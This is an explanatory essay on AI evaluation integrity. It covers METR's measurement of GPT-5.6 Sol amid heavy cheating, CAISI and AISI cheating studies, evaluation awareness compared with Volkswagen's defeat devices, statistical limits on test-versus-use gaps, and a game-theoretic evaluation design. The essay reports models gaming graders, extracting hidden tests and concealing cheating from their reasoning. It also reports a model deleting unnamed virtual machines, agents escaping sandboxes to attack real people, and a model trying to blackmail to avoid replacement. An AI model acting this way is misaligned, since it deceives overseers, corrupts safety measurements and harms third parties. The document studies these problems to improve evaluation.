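An AI agent that accepts every review comment makes CodeReviewBench less informative by accident. An agent taking the test can do more damage, because it can search for the answers or tamper with the scoring. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator that had earlier caught o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacking, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated so much that its score ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

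### Measuring ability in hours

METR scores models in hours because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person. The human testers have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code well would probably need less time.

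The test has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each one six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends mostly on the long ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

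### Three estimates for one model

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted information about the hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

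| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If a model cheats in all six attempts at a task, METR has no results from that task to use in fitting the curve.

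An invented example shows how a moderate amount of cheating can move the horizon so far. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, passes by cheating in 35% and fails in 25%. If cheating counts as failure, the curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 10 hours. If you discard the cheating runs, the model succeeds in 40 of every 65 remaining long runs, or 62%, and the horizon rises to 34 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 75% of the long runs and the horizon is 256 hours, because a curve that falls only from 90% to 75% between one and 16 hours doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task.

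Each method makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have solved none of those runs honestly, and counting it as success assumes the model would have solved them all. Discarding the runs assumes they were no harder for the model than the others. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, 11.3 hours may be about right. If it took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved anyway, its ability was higher than that. An underestimate would matter to METR, which tests models partly to find out whether they are capable enough to be dangerous.

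METR trusted none of the three figures. It relied instead on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise put the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

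A rough calculation supports METR's use of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. METR had found that horizons doubled every 89 to 131 days, depending on the starting year. Seven months of growth at those rates gives 16 to 28 hours, far below 270. But METR can't tell from the trend alone whether a model has departed from it. OpenAI also had a stake in the benchmark scores it supplied, and it had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the approval requirement didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

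### How often cheating succeeds

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its old test records for cheating in 2025. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that anyone would object.

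CAISI distinguishes two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information during the test that improperly reveals the answer. This can happen even if the model finished training before anyone wrote the question. In grader gaming, the model gets the automatic scorer to accept work that doesn't do what the task asked.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs passed by cheating |
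|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacking known software flaws) | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three AI models read the record of each run and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that cheating occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of 5 or more, after people had checked the successful ones. These checks removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases the AI models had missed.

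The rates also exclude failed attempts, which CAISI found were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. Averages also obscure differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI caught o4-mini gaming the grader in five of 498 runs, or 1%, and did not catch the other four models doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked in its own hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. It manually reviews the runs behind its published capability results, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated them.

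It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such pattern and thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally did cheat more. But that experiment used versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so the result may not apply to tests that can be passed honestly.

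### Why secrecy doesn't protect the test

Hiding tasks from a developer doesn't help if the model can reach the answers or the scorer from inside the test environment. CAISI found its highest rate of cheating on a non-public version of CVE-Bench that included private tasks. Some tasks had loopholes that several models found.

Secrecy can help loopholes survive, as it probably did with FrontierMath's errors. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, they could check the published records of past runs to see which leaderboard results were affected. The evaluator of a private test has to find such loopholes and check past runs alone. METR changed or removed some tasks in January 2026 because they were easy to game, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still finding ways to cheat five months later.

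METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes it less rewarding. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly and an 80% chance of getting past the scorer by cheating. Cheating gives the higher expected score unless reviewers catch at least 87.5% of it. If the model could instead solve the task honestly 80% of the time, cheating would never give a higher expected score. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on the hard tasks that largely determine the horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from a good result at METR, but models can learn in training that fooling a scorer earns reward, and may then try to fool the scorer in a test.

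### Isolation against realism

Cutting off the internet is the simplest way to keep a model from looking up answers. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says its coding tests now run fully offline. In its hacking tests, models can install software and visit approved sites.

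However, programmers use the internet all the time. In CAISI's records, models mostly went online to install software, and some consulted documentation. An offline test penalises a model for not remembering things that a programmer would look up in seconds. Deleting a project's history removes the later fixes, but it also removes information that programmers use to understand why the code looks as it does. A better compromise is to delete only the later history and provide an offline copy of the documentation, much as FrontierMath Erdős gives models a library of old papers. Someone has to prepare that copy and check it for answers.

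In July 2026, by contrast, AISI left the internet on while testing whether models could break into a simulated network, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach.

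AISI thinks configuration mistakes contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into treating the task as impossible to solve within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Isolation can fail too. The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

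### Protecting the scorer

An evaluator can also keep the scoring files where the model can't change them. SWE-bench Verified restores its original tests before grading, so every attempt in CAISI's records to alter them failed. Evaluators can add hidden checks to catch solutions written only to pass the visible ones. This takes engineering work for each benchmark, and hidden tests can wrongly reject good solutions, as they did in SWE-bench Pro.

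Preventing leaks through feedback during the task is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about one task's hidden tests within a single run, much as Kaggle competitors can learn about hidden test data from leaderboard scores over many submissions. METR could withhold feedback until the end, but this would again make the task less realistic, because programmers normally test their work as they go.

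When people score a test instead of software, there is no automatic scorer for a model to attack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. But human scoring is slow and expensive, and Chatbot Arena shows that style can influence people's judgments.

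### Reading transcripts and rewriting instructions

However a test is designed, someone has to check what the model did. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process, which includes setting up the model and repairing broken runs as well as looking for cheating, usually takes at least one to two weeks. AISI worries that faster model releases will pressure evaluators to skip such checks.

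Even reviewers who catch most cheating runs can leave a noticeable error in the measured horizon. In the invented example, the horizon was 10 hours when every cheating run counted as a failure. If reviewers miss one cheating run in five, the apparent success rate on 16-hour tasks rises from 40% to 47%, and the measured horizon rises to 14 hours.

Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders catch some of what the reviewers miss, but it would also reveal the tasks. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset and keeping the rest private. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace reviewing the transcripts. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

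The easiest remedy is to write clearer instructions. CAISI realised that it had never told models not to look up Cybench solutions online. Its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict, banning searches that a human security researcher would consider normal. It rewrote both sets of rules, which also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

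Detailed rules can also hide a fault that users will encounter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to assume an action was allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. In one case during the company's internal use, the model ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user hadn't named, and unsaved work may have been lost on one of them. Most users won't list everything a model mustn't do, so a test with a complete list of rules is a worse measure of how the model will behave for them, though a better measure of what it can do honestly.

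### When the cheating disappears

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because the model cheated openly, and because OpenAI detected similar behaviour in its own use of the model and told METR about it. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. It partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, since a model punished for what it writes in its reasoning might learn to conceal its intentions.

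By the same argument, a future model that cheated much less could worry METR more, because it might have become more honest or might have learned to avoid detection. METR had specific reasons for concern, since the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. METR says a test before release can't settle which explanation is right, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* raises the same problem about evaluation awareness, because GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 had.

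METR's reassurance is limited, because monitors that caught a model cheating clumsily might still miss a more careful one. AISI's finding that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning makes this possibility more troubling.

By December 2026, some newer models cheated very rarely on at least one test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan that tests for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time.

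Google's result shows that the scenarios offer plenty of chances to cheat and that Gray Swan can detect at least some of the cheating. OpenAI's low rate could plausibly reflect real improvement, since the company had called reducing this behaviour a major focus of its research. But a public ranking also gives developers a reason to lower the rate of detected cheating, which they can do by making models either more honest or better at hiding their cheating.

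Impossible tasks, like those from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, avoid part of this problem. If nobody can solve a task honestly, a pass proves cheating, even if the model hides it. Such tasks don't measure ability, and they may provoke cheating that wouldn't occur in ordinary work. Still, repeated failure on them would be better evidence of honesty than a transcript that shows no cheating, unless the model had recognised the tasks as traps.

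## Models that can tell a test from real use

For years Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the test procedure, the car used its full emission controls. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

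In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW X5 stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could meet it on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software responsible. The software had cost very little to write compared with better exhaust treatment, but by 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion.

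A 2014 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation found that new diesel cars in Europe emitted about seven times the limit on the road. Manufacturers didn't need illegal software to create much of that gap, because the European laboratory test was so gentle that they could tune engines to it. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass an on-road test, which the European Commission had been preparing since before the scandal. At first, cars in this test could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the limit in January 2020.

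An AI model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests.

### What models say about being tested

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes using a second language model to read Muse Spark's reasoning in the company's alignment tests, which examine conduct such as honesty. The second model marked each sample for any sign that Muse Spark suspected a test, even an ambiguous one, and separately for explicit recognition and for certainty. It also judged whether the suspicion had influenced Muse Spark's behavior.

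According to the report's summary, Muse Spark suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. These lower figures are better supported, because the published results for nine tests average 17.6% and 0.9%.

These averages count every test equally. Two versions of DeceptionBench, which asks a model to deceive someone, had suspicion rates of about 36% each, while the other four public tests ranged from 7% to 12%. Pooling all the samples instead gives rates of about 10% for public tests and 1.2% for internal ones.

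Meta suggests that Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or that the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic. The tests also cover different subjects, and an order to lie probably looks like a test wherever it comes from. Meta could separate these explanations by writing new, private scenarios in the style of DeceptionBench. If Muse Spark suspected those of being tests just as often, familiarity with the public test wouldn't be the main cause.

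Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, told Meta that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In Apollo's tests for OpenAI, reported in the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that its alignment was being tested, compared with 43% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the newer model may be less aware of tests or may just be less likely to show that awareness.

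By contrast, OpenAI's own monitoring found slightly more "metagaming" in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming is a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The two results can both be right because they come from different tests and count different things. For the same reason, Apollo's percentages don't show whether OpenAI's or Meta's models are more aware of being tested.

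Apollo also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often misidentified what a test was for. In one assessment of whether models deliberately underperform, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that makes this mistake may game a test badly. But gaming a test doesn't always require identifying its purpose, and Volkswagen's software only had to detect that a test was under way.

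### What models detect without saying so

A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. It may react to the format of an exam question without mentioning exams. Training can also discourage it from mentioning a test without making it worse at recognising one.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use by giving complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asking which of the two each came from. Separately, they searched the original reasoning for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment.

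| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use, built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench (public) | 100% | 0% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% |
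| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.9% | 0% |

In the tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about one transcript in 83, although the fresh copy identified every transcript as a test. The zeros in the last three rows are less surprising, because those tests measure ability rather than alignment. The fresh copy had the advantage of seeing the whole transcript and answering a direct question, so its score shows what GPT-5.2 could work out. The share of tests the model noticed while doing the tasks probably lies between the two columns.

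The private tests were almost as easy to recognise as the public ones. The fresh copy mostly relied on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Keeping questions secret therefore doesn't hide that they are test questions.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark mentioned a test with samples in which it didn't. It reports a statistically significant difference on three of 20 tests, although the published comparison covers only nine. On AbstentionBench, which scores models on admitting when they can't answer, Muse Spark correctly admitted this in 82% of the samples that mentioned a test and 57% of the others. When asked about a missing image, it made something up in 14% of the samples that mentioned a test and 32% of the others. When given conflicting instructions, it followed the right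 ones slightly more often in samples that mentioned a test.

Suspicion may not have caused these differences, because a question with an obvious catch is easier to answer well and also looks more like a test. Even if suspicion explained the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points, because 8.5% of the samples showed suspicion.

The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the more its suspicion could affect the overall result. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes a test in which the model runs a company's email and can protect its goals or avoid replacement only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark 1.1 suspected a test in 75% of samples. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of those samples and 4.1% of the rest.

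The previous version had acted harmfully in 47.7% of samples, so most of the improvement would remain even if the true rate were 4.1%. But in some of the samples that don't mention testing, the model may have recognised the test without saying so. The rate for a model that believed the scenario could therefore be higher than 4.1%, and Meta can't measure it by sorting transcripts. A better experiment would change the clues that the scenario is a test while keeping the dilemma the same.

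### Why a test should resemble real use

There is a limit to how much a model can gain by behaving differently in tests, and it depends on how much the tests differ from real use. Call everything the model sees in one case a situation, x. Let p(x) be the share of test cases in which that situation occurs and q(x) its share in real use. Let g(x) be the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model behaves well in it. A fixed model has the same g(x) in both settings, because identical inputs give it nothing to tell them apart by. So

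good conduct in tests − good conduct in use = Σ g(x) [p(x) − q(x)].

The model gains the most by always behaving well in situations that are more common in tests (g = 1) and never in the others (g = 0). The difference then equals the sum of p(x) − q(x) over all situations where p(x) is larger, which is also

D = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Statisticians call D the total variation distance. It is 0 if the test and real use contain the same situations in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no situation in common. Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a model that behaves worse in tests, so a fixed model's conduct in tests and in use can't differ by more than D.

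Suppose a model flags 20% of test cases and 2% of real cases as tests. Relying on that flag can make its rate of good behavior at most 18 percentage points higher in testing than in real use. The gap is that large if the model behaves well in every case it flags and in no others. If it also behaves well in 90% of the cases it doesn't flag, the rates are 92% in testing and 90.2% in real use, a gap of 1.8 points.

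A better detector could gain more, because D is the largest difference in flagging rates that any detector could achieve. An evaluator who measures a difference of 18 points knows only that D is at least 18 points. For the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues studied, D must be at least 93 points, since GPT-5.2 flagged nearly all of the tests and about 5% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, the flagging rates differed by an encouraging 0.26 points, but Williams and colleagues hadn't trained the detector to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and one built for that purpose might do better.

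For the same reason, a representative test still needs secrecy or fresh cases. If an evaluator publishes 500 real conversations, a developer can train a model to recognise those exact conversations, which will almost never occur again in use. D is then close to 1 for that list, however ordinary the conversations are. The limit is useful when the evaluator draws new cases after the developer finishes the model, or keeps the cases hidden until then.

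Small differences also add up over long tasks. If the distance between a simulated computer's reply to each command and a real computer's is at most 0.1 points, whatever has happened before, then after 200 commands D could be as high as 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 points.

### Building tests from real conversations

OpenAI has long tested its models on real conversations, but it mostly chose difficult ones that earlier models had handled badly. Those tests help find weaknesses, but they can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues instead sampled conversations at random. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and had another model check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

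The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation was right in 12 and the difficult conversations in seven.

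The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

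Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the computer's replies in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When they asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original code, past replies and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 42%, so the imitation was still somewhat recognisable.

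Privacy limits how representative these tests can be. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. People may save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, and businesses may give models more power to act, so the tests could miss some important kinds of misbehaviour.

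Privacy also leaves the best test material with the companies whose models need testing. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share real conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance.

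An outside evaluator could send its test to the developer to run on private conversations, but the evaluator would then have to trust how the developer sampled them. An auditor with supervised access to the records could check the sampling without publishing anyone's conversations.

### Telling a model that the target is real

An AI model may behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which emitted less pollution when they detected a test. In a hacking exercise, breaking into computers is the task, so a model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise may attack it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had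 connected it to the open internet.

The same mistake might seem to explain the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026, in which agents acted against real people during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. To try to get malicious code into a public software project, it used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

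The institute examined this explanation in an October 2026 study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often described the attack as harmful.

Mythos 5 may not have believed the warning. Evaluators can write "this is real" in a test too, and a model that has seen many tests has reason to doubt it. If Mythos 5 did doubt it, adding the sentence does little to make a test realistic. Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have believed the warning and attacked anyway, in which case its bad conduct had little to do with evaluation awareness. A more realistic test would then measure the problem accurately, but only better training or stronger safeguards would fix it.

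Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also more often mentioned being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. The lower attack rate can't settle that, because either could produce it. Records of how the newer models behave in real use would be better evidence, if comparable situations arise there.

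### Is gaming an indistinguishable test the same as behaving well?

If a model can't tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test only if it also behaves well in use, whatever its motives or its developer's. With a distance of 1 point between test and real use, a model that behaves well in 99% of test cases must behave well in at least 98% of real ones, apart from sampling error. For common situations, this arithmetic seems right to me, and it's a strong reason to build tests from real use.

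 The scoring still has to be sound, though, because a model that learns to flatter a biased grader will flatter its users as well.

The claim is much weaker for rare situations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, so a slightly rarer kind would fall outside their search and could still occur almost 30 times in every million. Serious harm is also possible when the distance D is small, because D measures only the share of cases that differ, not how harmful each one could be. If D is 0.1 percentage points, a model that handles a million payments a day could steal from 1,000 of them and never do so in the test.

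Tests are harder to disguise when the stakes are high, because the most dangerous situations are also the hardest to imitate. An evaluator can replay a million requests for recipes, but it can't give an untested model control of a real power grid, so it has to build a simulation, which the model may recognise. A model could therefore behave well in every ordinary case, tested or not, and misbehave only when it has real power. Evaluators can include more high-stakes cases and correct for the imbalance when they estimate how often the model misbehaves overall, but those cases still have to be convincing.

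The limit also applies only to a fixed model and the kind of use the evaluator sampled. After a release, developers change models and their instructions, users find new uses, and attackers share the prompts that work, so a prompt nobody thought of during testing can become common within days. If real use moves a distance of 5 points from what the evaluator sampled, the possible gap between test and use grows by up to 5 points, even if the original test was perfect.

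European regulators deal with a similar problem by retesting cars after some time on the road. AI developers can likewise compare their predictions with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI couldn't do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation method too much for the old predictions and the new measurements to be comparable.

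## Withholding tasks at random: a game between evaluator and developer

To build a test from real use, an evaluator must know what people use AI for, and it rarely knows all of it. Developers may know more, because they see their customers' conversations and can pay for their own tests. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how an evaluator with an incomplete list of abilities can get a better-informed developer to work on the missing ones. They propose keeping the developer uncertain about what the list contains.

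### The players and the order of moves

The game starts from a set of tasks, F, that contains everything people need AI to do. A task can be a single question or a whole dataset, and |F| is the number of tasks. Each task has a weight that reflects how often people need it, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator wants the model with the highest weighted average score over all of F, while the developer wants the highest published score.

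Neither side knows all of F. The evaluator has tests for some tasks, the developer knows of a different and possibly larger group, and some tasks haven't occurred to either of them. A developer might have private tests for a danger the evaluator has never considered. The developer also doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has tests for, so it has to guess how likely each one is to be tested.

The game has three steps:

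1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The choice may include a random draw.
2. The developer sees the announcement and builds a model.
3. The evaluator makes the draw, tests the model and publishes the score.

The developer moves second and can adapt to any rule, so the evaluator has to choose a rule with that response in mind.

### Why a published list can't reward untested abilities

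If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no list that leaves out part of F can guarantee the best model for society. Any model that falls short of the top published score could still do far better than every other model on an unlisted task, and that task could matter more than the whole list. Society would then be better off with that model, but the developer will build one that scores higher on the list.

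The proof shows that every incomplete list fails in some possible world, which may not be ours. A developer's narrow focus does harm when abilities compete for resources, but would do little if practice on listed tasks also improved everything else. In their experiments, Truong and colleagues describe a model by its strength in each skill and require the squares of those strengths to add up to no more than 1. With eight equally important skills, a developer that spreads its effort evenly gets 0.35 on each. A developer that concentrates on four published skills gets 0.50 on those and zero on the rest. This raises its published score but lowers its average over all eight skills from 0.35 to 0.25.

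### What secrecy and a random draw change

Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its list secret, draws one task from it at random and uses the result as the score. A developer that wants the highest expected score will then decide how much to work on each task based on how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn. If it thinks all eight skills are equally likely to come up, it will work on all eight, even if the evaluator can test only four.

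The scheme depends on the developer's uncertainty about what is on the list. If the developer knew that the list covered only four skills, a random draw from it would still reward only those four. In a single round, scoring the model on the whole secret list would create the same incentive as drawing one task. The scheme is therefore partly a bluff, since the developer works on abilities the evaluator can't test because it can't rule out that the evaluator can test them. In Lazear's exam model, by contrast, the examiner could ask about any item.

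Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose if the developer guesses wrong. Let B be the largest difference that any single task can show between two models, and let D again be the total variation distance, this time between the developer's beliefs about the test and what people need. Then

loss to society ≤ 4B × D.

If the developer's beliefs match what people need, D is zero and the developer builds the best model for society.

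The guarantee weakens quickly as the developer's beliefs about the test diverge from people's needs. Suppose people's needs are 20% coding, 30% writing, 20% medical advice and 30% safety, while the developer expects the test to be 50% coding, 25% writing, 10% medical advice and 15% safety. D is then 0.30, and the formula limits the loss to 1.2B. No model can fall short of the best by more than B anyway, so this limit adds no information. The same is true whenever D is more than one quarter.

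A slightly different proof gives a limit half as large. Let d be the best model's lead over the developer's model on a given task. The developer prefers its own model, so the average of d, weighted by the developer's beliefs, can't be above zero. The average weighted by people's needs can therefore be at most

Σ (need − belief) × d ≤ B × Σ |need − belief| = 2B × D.

This version is informative only when D is below one half. In the example, it limits the loss to 0.6B, or 60 points on a 100-point scale, which is still not very reassuring.

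Nobody seems to have measured what developers believe about hidden tests. Truong and colleagues argue that developers have recently been well informed about new abilities, citing OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath as an example. But a developer can know about an ability and still doubt that any test will cover it. If no leaderboard has ever tested for a particular danger, a developer has good reason to expect the next one won't either.

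### What the developer learns from each round

A score from one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws k tasks per round, publishes the average score and reveals which tasks it used. If scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the average is about σ²/k. With a larger k, the score is more precise, but the developer also learns more about what the evaluator tests.

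After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks. Truong and colleagues assume that it combines what it has seen with its original belief, and that what it has seen gets a share of

kt / (kt + |F|).

If the original belief matched people's needs, D can't exceed this share. With 400 tasks in F and 10 revealed per round, the share is 20% after 10 rounds and 50% after 40. It passes one quarter in the 14th round, after which the 4B guarantee gives no information. If the evaluator reveals only one task per round, the guarantee lasts for 133 rounds.

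This calculation favors the evaluator because it assumes that the developer starts with the right beliefs and gives them up slowly. The |F| in the formula means that the developer gives its original belief the same weight as 400 observed tasks. If the weight were only 40 tasks, the share would reach 50% after 4 rounds instead of 40 rounds.

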